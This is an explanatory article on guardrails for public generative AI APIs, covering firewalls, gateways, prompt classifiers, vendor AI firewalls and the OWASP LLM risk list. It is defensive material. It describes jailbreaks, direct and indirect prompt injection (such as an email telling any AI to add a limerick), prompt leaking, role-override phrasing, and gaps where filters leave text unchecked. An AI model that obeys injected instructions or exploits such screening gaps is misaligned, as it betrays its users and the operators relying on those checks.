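# Input guardrails for generative AI APIs: content filters, web application firewalls, adversarial input detection and rate limits

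## Public AI endpoints and how they are abused

Input guardrails are checks that a company places around a generative AI model to keep people from misusing it. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to text, and companies sell access to them over the internet through application programming interfaces (APIs). A developer's program usually sends each request to an endpoint, a network address that the provider publishes, and receives the answer from it, rather than running its own copy of the model. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of a word.

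Anyone who can open an account can use a public endpoint. Some people use it to get output that the provider forbids, to collect answers for building a copy of the model, or to run up somebody else's bill. Providers train their models to refuse some of these requests. A guardrail is a check outside that training that can block or alter a request or an answer, or escalate it for closer review.

### The path of a request

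When a customer types a question into the assistant on a travel agency's website, the agency's program adds its own instructions for the model (the system prompt) and sends everything to the provider's endpoint with an API key. The key is a secret string that the agency received when it opened its account. It identifies the organisation that pays, not the customer who typed the question. A thief who has copied the key can send requests that appear to come from the agency.

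A request first reaches the network edge, the servers that receive traffic ahead of the provider's own machines and are often run by another company. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors* documentation, Cloudflare rejects ordinary requests above 128 MB before they reach Anthropic's API servers. At roughly four bytes per token of English, 128 MB holds about 32 million tokens of plain text, so this limit blocks only extremely large requests. A web application firewall (WAF), which applies rules to each request, can also run at the edge. Requests are encrypted in transit, so a WAF there can apply rules to their wording only if the edge decrypts them. OpenAI has Cloudflare do this within the region for its US and EU regional addresses. A WAF there can then check the sender's network address and the request's size, format and wording, but traditional rules match patterns in the wording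 without interpreting what the request asks for.

The request next reaches the gateway, the software that decides whether this account may make this request now. Anthropic's error codes show roughly what a gateway checks. Separate codes cover a malformed, revoked or expired key; a billing problem; a key without permission to use the resource; and an organisation that has reached its rate limit (a cap on use over a period) or its monthly spending cap. Malformed requests also fail, including some in which the developer's program has edited the model's earlier reasoning before sending the conversation back. The gateway tracks requests, tokens and spending well, but it doesn't examine content, so it counts a thousand questions about Lisbon the same way as a thousand attempts to extract forbidden output.

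The prompt check is the only step that evaluates what the text means. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual design, with a prompt filter before the model and a response filter after it. Each filter needs its own run of a separate guard model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common production order for the checks in this design. Fixed text patterns are checked first because this adds almost no delay. Next, a classifier model scores how likely the text is to belong to a category such as "harmful". Validators then check business rules and output format, and another layer tracks the dialogue where an attack might build up over several turns.

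Checking the prompt first saves money because it can stop an attack before the system uses any computation on an answer, as *NeuroFilter* (2026) points out. But the check has to predict quickly, from the prompt alone, whether the answer will be harmful. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) traces many jailbreaks to an imbalance between the filter, which accepts or rejects a prompt after a fast, shallow analysis, and the model, which may reason about the same text at length. A prompt whose meaning becomes clear only after long reasoning can get past the filter and still be usable by the model.

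The system prompt, the customer's question and any documents the agency's program has fetched all reach the model in one context window, the stretch of text it takes in at once. The model has no reliable way to tell who wrote which part. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls this a basic architectural property of LLM applications: instructions and data mix in the window with no enforced separation, and the model resolves conflicts between them through learned heuristics.

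The answer check runs on the finished text, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will produce. It still has no access to what happened inside the model, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* says that by this stage the attack has already succeeded. That is true of an assistant that has already cancelled a booking, but it seems too strong for a plain answer, because the provider can still withhold the text before anyone reads it. Withholding is harder when the answer is streamed, as many programs request, because the text is sent piece by piece as the model writes it. The check must then either judge fragments or hold the text back and lose the speed that streaming was meant to provide.

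Finally, providers can use logs to compare requests over days or weeks. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and by default the company keeps them for up to 30 days. It leaves out the content of customers it has approved for "Zero Data Retention", who become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies. Whatever the customer's setting, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. A provider's logs don't cover what the same person does at another provider.

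### The abuses

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give output that its provider forbids. Suppose a provider forbids its model to reveal how films end. A user who gets an ending out of the model by disguising the question has jailbroken it, and a disguise that works for most films is a universal jailbreak. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a jailbreak using sets. If **O** is the set of objectives that the system may pursue and *o*₀ is the objective of the user's prompt, the prompt is a jailbreak when *o*₀ ∉ **O**. Whether an objective belongs to **O** does not depend on who is asking. In the paper's example, giving instructions for a biological weapon stays outside **O** even when an authenticated researcher requests them.

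Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might persuade the travel assistant to do algebra homework. The provider allows algebra, so the objective is inside **O**, but the agency told the assistant to stick to travel. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* calls this goal hijacking and distinguishes it from prompt leaking, in which the user gets the assistant to repeat its hidden instructions. A filter for harmful content won't flag an algebra problem, which is one reason a system secure against jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to direct injection.

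In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. *LocalAlign* (2026) splits the input into a trusted command and untrusted data, and assumes that the attacker can change only the data. For example, when a user asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox, the request is the command and the incoming mail is the data. If one message tells any AI that reads it to finish with a limerick, and the summary ends in a limerick, the injection has worked. The user asked for nothing unusual and may never have opened that message, so a provider that bans the user's account punishes the victim of the attack.

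Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) or to reproduce its abilities. A company might pay for access to a model that writes good recipes, store a hundred thousand of them, and train its own small model on the collection. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, a normal technique that becomes extraction when the original model's owner has not given permission. Each prompt is an ordinary request for a recipe, so a prompt check could scan all hundred thousand without detecting anything to block.

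Consumption abuse covers running up a victim's bill and exhausting a service's capacity. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance), calls the attack on the bill "denial of wallet." Suppose output costs $10 per million tokens, so the travel assistant's typical 500-token answer costs half a cent. Someone runs a script overnight that requests enormous packing lists, and each answer is 50,000 tokens long and costs 50 cents. Ten thousand of these answers cost the agency $5,000. Over twelve hours, that is only about 14 requests a minute, which the agency might not notice on a busy website if it counts requests but not tokens.

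### The OWASP categories

Developers and auditors often classify these abuses using the numbered categories in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. The abuses above fall into its categories as follows.

| Abuse | Who supplies the text | Who is harmed first | Category in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The provider, and third parties if the output is dangerous | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
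| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer | LLM01 Prompt Injection; leaked instructions come under LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, through a document or web page | The user | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| Model extraction | A customer | The provider | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |
| Consumption abuse | A customer, an outsider or a key thief | Whoever pays, and other customers if capacity runs out | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |

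OWASP counts jailbreaking as a subset of direct injection, according to a guide to the new edition by Respan, a vendor of testing tools. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* distinguishes them by the attacker's goal. This distinction is more useful for choosing a defence, because a classifier for harmful content can help against jailbreaking but may do nothing about direct injection. Extraction had its own category, Model Theft, in the 2023 edition. OWASP moved it into Unbounded Consumption in 2025 because copying a model through its endpoint takes a great many answers, so limits on consumption also make copying harder.

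The numbering changes between editions, so an identifier without a year is ambiguous (LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025). The other categories in the 2026 list are Sensitive Information Disclosure, Excessive Agency, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, Misinformation, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. Most of them concern how a developer builds the application around the model, or where the model and its data came from.

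Prompt injection ranks first mainly because practitioners worry about it. Earlier editions ranked risks only by a vote of practitioners. For 2026, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP also gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases and found 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and the vote for three quarters. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be true, but the low count could also mean that the attacks are rare, or that victims seldom notice or report them, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

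According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's main advice on injection is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. The travel agency can follow this advice by not giving its assistant the power to issue refunds. The advice helps much less against a jailbreak for dangerous information, because the text itself is the harm and there is no permission to take away. The provider has to rely on the model refusing to write the text or on a check that catches it.

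### Refusal training and guardrails

Refusal training changes the model itself. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reviews the main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. In Constitutional AI, the model critiques its own answers and AI feedback replaces much of the human labelling. Both methods give the model a tendency to decline certain requests, which it keeps wherever it runs.

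Guardrails work without changing the model itself. Meta runs a set of guardrails called LlamaFirewall in production, which combines a jailbreak detector, a check on an agent's reasoning and a scanner for insecure code. With NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, developers can add checks to the input, dialogue, retrieved documents, executed actions and output.

A model's own refusals and separate guardrails cover for each other's weaknesses. The model can apply its full reasoning to a request, which a simple filter cannot do, but the text it judges may also be steering it. A separate classifier is used only for screening, and a prompt that manipulates the model must also get past this second system. Guardrails are also quicker to change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends managing their configuration like code, with versions, reviews and tests against known attacks, so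 a team can respond to a new attack without retraining the model. A developer who rents a model through an endpoint usually cannot retrain its refusals, but can always put a filter in front of it.

Guardrails also add computation and false refusals, as *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) notes. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgment that the developer specifies, and somebody must then choose the threshold, the score above which a detector acts. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lower either. Because legitimate requests usually far outnumber attacks, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

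*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* warns that even a high detection rate does not show how much a guardrail adds to a model's own refusals. Suppose a model already refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, and a guard in front of it also flags 90, for a detection rate of 90%. The guard prevents no harmful answers if it flags the same 90 prompts, but it prevents all ten if it flags the ones the model would have answered.

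## Web application firewalls and prompts

A conventional web application firewall counts signs of attack in a request and blocks the request if the total is too high. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes this method in the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a collection of rules that administrators can run on their own firewalls and some vendors build into theirs. The firewall first parses the request into headers, which are short labelled fields, and a body, which holds the content. It then compares each part with the rules, many of which are text patterns. One rule matches if the header that should give the body's length contains anything other than digits.

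Each match adds points to a running total called the anomaly score, rather than blocking the request immediately: 5 for a critical rule, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. Once all the request rules have run, the firewall blocks the request if the score is 5 or more. It scores the response separately and withholds it if that score is 4 or more.

Suppose three requests reach the travel agency's website. A slightly odd one matches a single warning rule, scores 3 and gets through. Another matches a warning and a notice and scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the firewall blocks it. The third is an attack on the agency's database that matches four critical rules and scores 20. If the agency gets too many false alarms and raises the threshold to 7, the firewall still stops the database attack, but it now lets through a request with a malformed length header, which matches one critical rule and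 scores 5. CRS has more than 50 rules for SQL injection, the best-known kind of database attack, but a rarer attack may match only one rule, which is why CRS recommends a threshold of 5.

Some vendors choose different thresholds. Cloudflare's version of the rules defaults to 40, and customers can pick 25 or 60 instead. At 5 points per critical rule, a request would need eight critical matches to reach 40, so the agency's 20-point attack would get past these rules. The CRS project calls this "not a proper implementation". Cloudflare is cautious because, as it warns, ordinary file uploads may set off the rules at 25.

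### SQL injection and prompt injection

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose the agency's program looks up bookings by pasting the customer's surname into an SQL command, between two apostrophes. A customer called O'Brien breaks the lookup, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and tries to run the rest as part of the command. An attacker who exploits the same mistake may be able to read or change the whole database.

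Firewalls work fairly well against this attack because the injected text has to work as SQL. SQL has a fixed grammar, so rule writers can list the constructions that rarely appear in a real surname. The agency's developers can also fix the underlying flaw with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the surname to the database separately. The database then never interprets the surname as an instruction, whatever it contains, so an attack that gets past the firewall has no effect.

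Prompt injection has no fixed syntax for a firewall rule to match. The planted email that asked for a limerick was ordinary English, and the same request would work in different words or another language. Harmless prompts can also resemble code: a traveller who types "select a few hotels from the list where breakfast is free" has used three SQL keywords. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* says nobody can write a text pattern that catches prompt injection, because users can phrase the attack in too many ways. Cloudflare has an interest in saying this because it sells an alternative to text patterns, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, makes the same criticism of filters that block known bad phrases.

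The criticism is part of a broader argument that the NCSC published in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns that security professionals who know SQL injection tend to assume that prompt injection is the same kind of problem with the same kind of fix. Fixes for SQL injection and similar flaws enforce a separation between data and instructions that the system already makes. An LLM's context window has no such separation. Developers can try to add one by training a model to favour their instructions or by marking which parts of the text are data. These measures can make an attack less likely to work, but they don't rule it out, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

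The post also says that an LLM doesn't understand text as a person does, but I don't think the argument needs this.

A human clerk can understand every word of a forged memo and still obey it. Better models may follow fewer injected instructions, but that alone would not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does. A different architecture might provide it, and the post's claim covers only current LLMs.

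David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Like OWASP, the post advises developers to limit what a successful trick can achieve. It recommends enforcing those limits with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The post borrows a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, while the travel assistant reads an email from an unknown hotel, it should not be able to open other customers' bookings, because the hotel couldn't open them.

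The remaining advice is to make attacks harder and to watch for them. Attackers usually need several attempts, so logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and says that an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Websites widely adopted better defaults against SQL injection only after a decade of breaches, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most of their applications.

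### AI firewalls

Several companies now sell filters that use AI models to screen prompts, often alongside a conventional firewall. Cloudflare sells AI Security for Apps, formerly called Firewall for AI. Google has Model Armor, Akamai has Firewall for AI, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) has Bedrock Guardrails.

Such a filter has to find the prompt before it can check it. Cloudflare first identifies which of a customer's endpoints lead to an LLM. Most LLM endpoints take more than a second to respond, and 80% of them send data at less than 4 KB per second, so Cloudflare looks for slow endpoints and filters out other slow services, such as QR code generators. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) describes how the filter then searches the request for the fields where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers put the prompt. If it doesn't recognise the layout,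 it scans the whole request body. This can cause false alarms, because a customer's name in an unrelated field may trigger the personal data detector even though the model never receives it.

Bedrock Guardrails relies on the developer to tag the user's text. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that an attack can closely resemble a system prompt. For example, if a developer's system prompt says "You are a banking assistant", a user who writes "You are a professional chef" is attacking it. With two of Bedrock's methods for calling a model, the filter for prompt attacks does not run if the developer forgets the tags.

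According to AWS, developers can also have Guardrails check only the user's input and skip search results and conversation history. This setting can miss indirect injections, which arrive through material such as search results. A filter in front of the agency's website has a similar gap because it scores what the customer types, not the web page the assistant fetches afterwards. Checks closer to the model can cover this material. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced checks on what an agent sends to its tools and what comes back. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Model Armor can scan PDFs and Word documents.

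The four products differ in how they score prompts and act on the scores. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* and Akamai's *Firewall for AI* describe the scores and actions each company's filters use.

| Product | Rating or setting for prompt attacks | Available actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Score from 1 to 99, where low means a likely injection | Log, challenge or block |
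| Google Cloud Model Armor | Low, medium or high confidence | Log only, or log and block |
| Akamai Firewall for AI | Risk score | Log, alter the answer, or deny |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Filter strength: none, low, medium or high | Detect only, or block |

These settings are easy to get backwards. Google's "High" flags only near-certain violations, while AWS's "High" applies the most filtering. Cloudflare's injection score is lower when an attack is more likely, the reverse of an anomaly score, so blocking everything below 50 stops more attacks and more legitimate prompts than blocking everything below 20. For scores below 40, Cloudflare suggests a challenge, which adds friction without blocking the user. That suits a chat window better than an API, where the caller is usually a program that can't complete a browser challenge.

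### Unchecked text

All of these filters let some text through unchecked, and a developer can mistake this for a clean result. According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a score of 100 means that Cloudflare did not score the request, so a rule that blocks scores below 20 will let it pass. Model Armor's injection filter has a limit of 10,000 tokens. If a text over the limit produces no match, Google Cloud returns a result meaning "skipped" instead of "no match found", and a program that checks only for matches will treat the two alike. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* reports that Google's Vertex AI platform can skip screening when Model Armor is unavailable. Developers can avoid the confusion by logging unchecked requests separately and deciding in advance which ones to block.

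Conventional firewalls also limit how much of a request they inspect. AWS's firewall inspects only the first 8 KB or 16 KB of a request body, depending on the service it protects, and customers can raise the 16 KB limit to 64 KB. If the firewall allows the request, the uninspected part goes through too. At four bytes per token, those limits come to about 2,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Many chat programs resend the whole conversation with every message, so a long, harmless chat could exceed the smaller limits. AWS advises customers to block oversized requests unless they have a reason to allow them. This works well for a booking form, but an assistant that reads long documents needs another check behind the firewall.

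Model Armor checks each prompt and each answer separately, so it can't detect an attack that becomes apparent only over several messages. It also doesn't decode encoded text.

By default, Bedrock Guardrails scans each piece of a streamed answer before sending it to the user. In the asynchronous mode that AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes, the user gets each piece immediately, and the filter blocks the rest of the answer if it finds a problem. The user may already have read some of the forbidden text by then.

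### Claims of effectiveness

The vendors' documentation explains how to configure these filters but gives little evidence of how well they work. Cloudflare calls a threshold of 30 a good balance for most applications, and Google Cloud describes the risk of false positives at its "High" setting as very low, but neither gives a false positive rate. Cloudflare's launch announcement and Akamai's product brief don't report detection rates, and none of these documents cites an independent test of accuracy. The independent audits Google mentions cover the security of its infrastructure.

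Akamai's claim to protect against model backdoors and data poisoning is also hard to believe as stated, because these usually enter a model during training, before the firewall handles any traffic. A filter might block a prompt that would trigger a backdoor, but it can't remove the backdoor.

Customers can measure some of this themselves. Cloudflare and Google both recommend logging suspicious prompts before blocking any. If the travel agency receives 10,000 legitimate prompts in a day and the filter flags 150 of them, the false positive rate is 1.5%. Reading the flagged prompts won't reveal the attacks the filter missed, so the agency also needs to test the filter on known attacks.

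### Where conventional firewalls still help

A conventional firewall is still useful when it can identify a bad request without interpreting the prompt, either from how the request arrives or because it targets a known software flaw. It can reject malformed requests before they reach a check that takes more computation. It can also cover gaps in AI firewalls. For example, Zuplo's *Akamai AI Firewall Policy* describes a gateway that skips Akamai's scan when it can't parse a request's body, and a firewall rule that rejects such requests would close that gap. The software that runs AI models also has ordinary security flaws, and Miggo, a security vendor, sells firewall rules for known flaws in AI frameworks such as LangChain and vLLM.

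Firewalls can also draw on information that a single website doesn't have. Akamai's *Responsible use of AI in App & API Protector and related solutions* describes models that rate a network address by its behaviour across Akamai's platform, and others that judge whether a request comes from a bot or a human. Bot detection is more useful on the travel agency's website than at the model provider's endpoint, where almost every legitimate caller is a program. Cloudflare lets customers combine bot detection with prompt inspection, for example by blocking a prompt only if it looks like an injection and probably comes from a bot. This rule reduces false alarms but lets through an attacker who types the prompt by hand.

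Stolen credentials can leave a pattern in network traffic too. AWS News' *AWS WAF Bot Control Managed Rule Group expands bot detection capabilities* (2024) reports that AWS's firewall can detect the reuse of one token across different networks and locations. These tokens identify a visitor's session, but the same reasoning applies to API keys. If the agency's servers always use its key from one data centre, and the key suddenly appears on forty networks in a dozen countries, somebody has probably copied it. If the servers have fixed network addresses, a firewall can accept the key only from those addresses, so a copy will not work elsewhere. Blocking individual bad addresses is less reliable, because an attacker can move to a new address and innocent users may share the old one.

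## Classifiers that judge the prompt

Developers build a prompt classifier by writing down what they forbid, collecting labelled examples, and training a model to reproduce the labels. Many open classifiers, which anyone can download and run, follow a pattern Meta set with Llama Guard in December 2023.

### Building a classifier

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) starts with six forbidden categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. It also gives guidelines for where each category begins. For instance, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, the guidelines forbid even a supportive answer unless it links to health resources.

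To build a set of examples, the researchers took the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research, then had a Llama model write answers. Meta's red team, which usually attacks the company's own systems, labelled the prompts and answers. Of the 13,997 prompts, it labelled 7,228 as safe and 3,915 as criminal planning, but only 89 as suicide and self-harm. The researchers set aside a quarter of the data for testing, so the classifier learned to recognise self-harm prompts from about 67 examples.

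Finally, they fine-tuned Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, on the labelled examples, making only about one pass through the data. Llama 2 could already read English, so it mainly had to learn the categories and the answer format.

Newer classifiers train on far more data, much of it written by other models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that Astroware AI trained on 1.26 million prompts. The company wrote a "constitution" of 46 policies, divided it into 2,940 subcategories, and generated prompts for each one, a method it adapted from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It paired every harmful subcategory with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, the corpus has prompts about committing arson and prompts about investigating it, and both mention accelerants. Without the investigators' prompts, the classifier could learn to flag the word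 "accelerant" regardless of the person's intent. The harmless prompts from these pairs make up 48% of the corpus, harmful prompts 35%, and everyday requests the rest.

Generated prompts still need labels. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team had several of its own models vote on each label. The votes matched a small set of human labels with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. If the voting models make the same mistake, the classifier learns the wrong label.

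### From the first token to a decision

To check a prompt, the developer's software sends Llama Guard the list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and each of these two words is a single token, so the software can use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score. If the answer is "unsafe", the model then lists the violated categories.

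Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant which souvenirs get people arrested at the airport. The question could come from a careful tourist or from a smuggler. The model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" a probability of 0.30, and spreads the other 0.10 over the rest of its vocabulary. The developer can use 0.60 as the score, or compare only the two words that matter:

score = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67

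Mistral, a French AI company, uses the same calculation for its guard model. According to *Shieldstral* (2026), the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and its score is

*s* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₀))

Here *z*₁ and *z*₀ are the logits of "yes" and "no", the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Only the difference between them affects the score. In the souvenir example, the difference is ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69, which again gives a score of 0.67. *Granite Guardian* (2024) proposes first adding up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", so that splitting probability between spellings doesn't distort the score.

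Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so a score of 0.67 would count as a violation. A developer can also set two thresholds. The agency could block prompts above 0.9, send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a slower model or a person, and let the rest through. The souvenir question would then be reviewed instead of refused. The agency could also show a warning, ask the customer to clarify, or just log the prompt. Thresholds can differ by category too. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of automatically blocking a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt but sending a less certain request for regulated professional advice to a reviewer.

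A score of 0.67 can be read as a 67% chance that the prompt is harmful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual share of harmful prompts at each level. Scores that are calibrated for one kind of traffic may not be for another. The agency's customers rarely ask about weapons, so a middling score on its website is more likely to be a false alarm than the same score on a site that attracts attackers.

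Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for doubtful cases. The Qwen team trained models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that some judged more strictly than others, and labelled a prompt controversial when the models disagreed. Developers can treat controversial prompts as unsafe or as safe. In the team's tests, each choice did better on some benchmarks and worse on others, probably because the benchmarks' creators had different standards for what counts as unsafe.

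### Small encoders

Encoders are among the fastest classifiers. They turn text into numbers that a program can sort, but they don't write text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes two encoders, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Their task is narrower than Llama Guard's, because they check only whether a prompt explicitly tries to override the instructions a model has already received. Prompt Guard should therefore label a plain request for something dangerous "benign" and a harmless attempt to override the model's instructions "malicious".

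The larger model took 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an A100 data-centre chip, and the smaller one took 19. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the larger model caught 97.5% of the English jailbreaks in Meta's private test, while its predecessor of the same size caught 21.2%. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective that penalises overconfidence on harmless prompts.

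In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) trained larger encoders, most with about 400 million parameters, on 120,021 prompts. Their models score jailbreaks and injections separately. On the researchers' own benchmark, their best model took 39 milliseconds per prompt, compared with about 800 for GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, on the same task.

An encoder trained on known attacks can fail badly on a different kind of attack. In one of Datta and Rajasekar's tests, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 66 of 67 indirect injections. Meta had dropped the separate label for injections from this version because it found the category too broad to be useful. An injection can add a new instruction without mentioning the existing ones, and Prompt Guard 2 isn't designed to detect that.

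A classifier's definition of an attack can also count harmless prompts as attacks. Datta and Rajasekar say a benchmark is wrong to label one request as a jailbreak. The request is about translating a historical novel for a class assignment, but it ends by telling the model to override all previous requests. The label would be correct under Meta's definition, which ignores the user's purpose.

Encoders can also sort prompts by type of harm. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one such encoder and reports 16 times the throughput of much larger guard models. Its developers still want it to be less sensitive to harmless trigger words and better at recognising harmful requests framed as role-play.

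### Language models with fixed categories

Language models fine-tuned on a fixed list of harms are larger. *TRACE* (2026) lists Llama Guard models with 7 billion parameters in 2023, 1 billion and 8 billion in 2024, and 12 billion in 2025. Google's ShieldGemma (2024) has up to 27 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. In the Qwen team's tests, the newer Llama Guard 4 scored below Llama Guard 3 on all seven English prompt benchmarks.

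Several 2026 releases are small. YuFeng-XGuard, which explains its judgments and accepts custom categories, has a version with 0.6 billion parameters. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a compact model aimed at injections, jailbreaks and disguised text. *Opir* (2026) states that developers can rarely shrink a language-model guard below 1 billion parameters without losing significant accuracy. HaloGuard is a counterexample in Astroware's tests, where its version with 0.8 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100, compared with 92.0 for its version with 4 billion.

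A developer can replace these categories, because Llama Guard takes the list as input with each prompt. Inan and colleagues had some success with this. During training, they removed categories at random so that the model would apply only the ones listed. But they trained it on a single set of definitions, and *TRACE* marks all the Llama Guard models as lacking support for custom risk categories. A developer with different rules may have to fine-tune the model again.

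This inflexibility causes mistakes even when the classifier works as trained. A question about how malware spreads may be routine on a site for security researchers and unwelcome on one that offers mental health support, yet a fixed classifier gives it the same label on both.

### Models that read a policy

A traditional classifier infers the policy behind its labels from what the unsafe examples have in common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with models that take a written policy together with the content, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. A developer can then change the rules by editing the policy. The travel agency could catch the algebra homework by forbidding requests unrelated to travel.

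OpenAI released two of these models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger one scored 46.3% on an internal OpenAI test that applied several policies at once, while the much larger GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%. The scores look low partly because a model gets credit only if it judges the text correctly under every policy. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

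OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning also takes time and computation, so for its own products OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the content they select to a reasoning model. In some cases the reasoning model runs in the background, and the user gets an answer before it finishes. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computation in some of the company's recent launches. Developers can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to see how it reached a verdict, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may misstate the policy.

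Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, can apply a policy quickly because it takes the policy as a question and answers in a single token. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the model has 3 billion parameters and runs on one graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Mistral trained it on 54.1 million samples, many of which pair the same text with different questions. A text about a kidnapping might get "yes" for a question about kidnapping and "no" for one about physical violence. The single-token answer leaves no room for an explanation. A developer with ten rules must also ask ten questions, or ask one broad question and not learn which rule the prompt broke.

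| | Small encoders | Language models with fixed categories | Models that read a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Prompt Guard 2, JavelinGuard | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral |
| Parameters | 22 million to about 600 million | 0.6 to 27 billion | 3 to 120 billion |
| Speed | Usually under 100 milliseconds | Slower, though one token can be enough for a score | One token for Shieldstral; much slower for gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning |
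| Changing the rules | Retrain | Usually retrain | Edit the policy or question |
| Typical failures | Unfamiliar attacks; harmless trigger words | Rules that don't suit the application | Vague policies; missed distinctions that a specially trained classifier would learn |

### Hosted services

Developers who don't want to run a classifier can call one that a cloud company hosts. OpenAI offers a free moderation service for text and images. OpenAI's *Moderation* lists 13 categories, most of them subdivisions of harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None is specifically for jailbreaks or prompt injection. The service returns a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category, and the developer decides how to respond. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which might be acceptable for a film archive but not for a children's site.

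A developer can also request moderation scores along with a model's answer. The model still answers normally, so the application must check the scores before showing the answer. Moderation covers what the model sends to its tools and what they return, but not the tools' names or descriptions. A developer who loads tool descriptions from an outside supplier therefore needs another check for them. If moderation fails, the developer gets an error in place of the scores, which the application must also handle.

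Microsoft's Prompt Shields look for attacks instead of harmful topics. One shield checks the user's prompt for attempts to get around the system's rules, and another checks documents for hidden instructions. Developers choose whether to scan user input, tool responses or both, and whether to block an attack or only record it. An assistant that fetches web pages needs its tool responses scanned to catch indirect injections.

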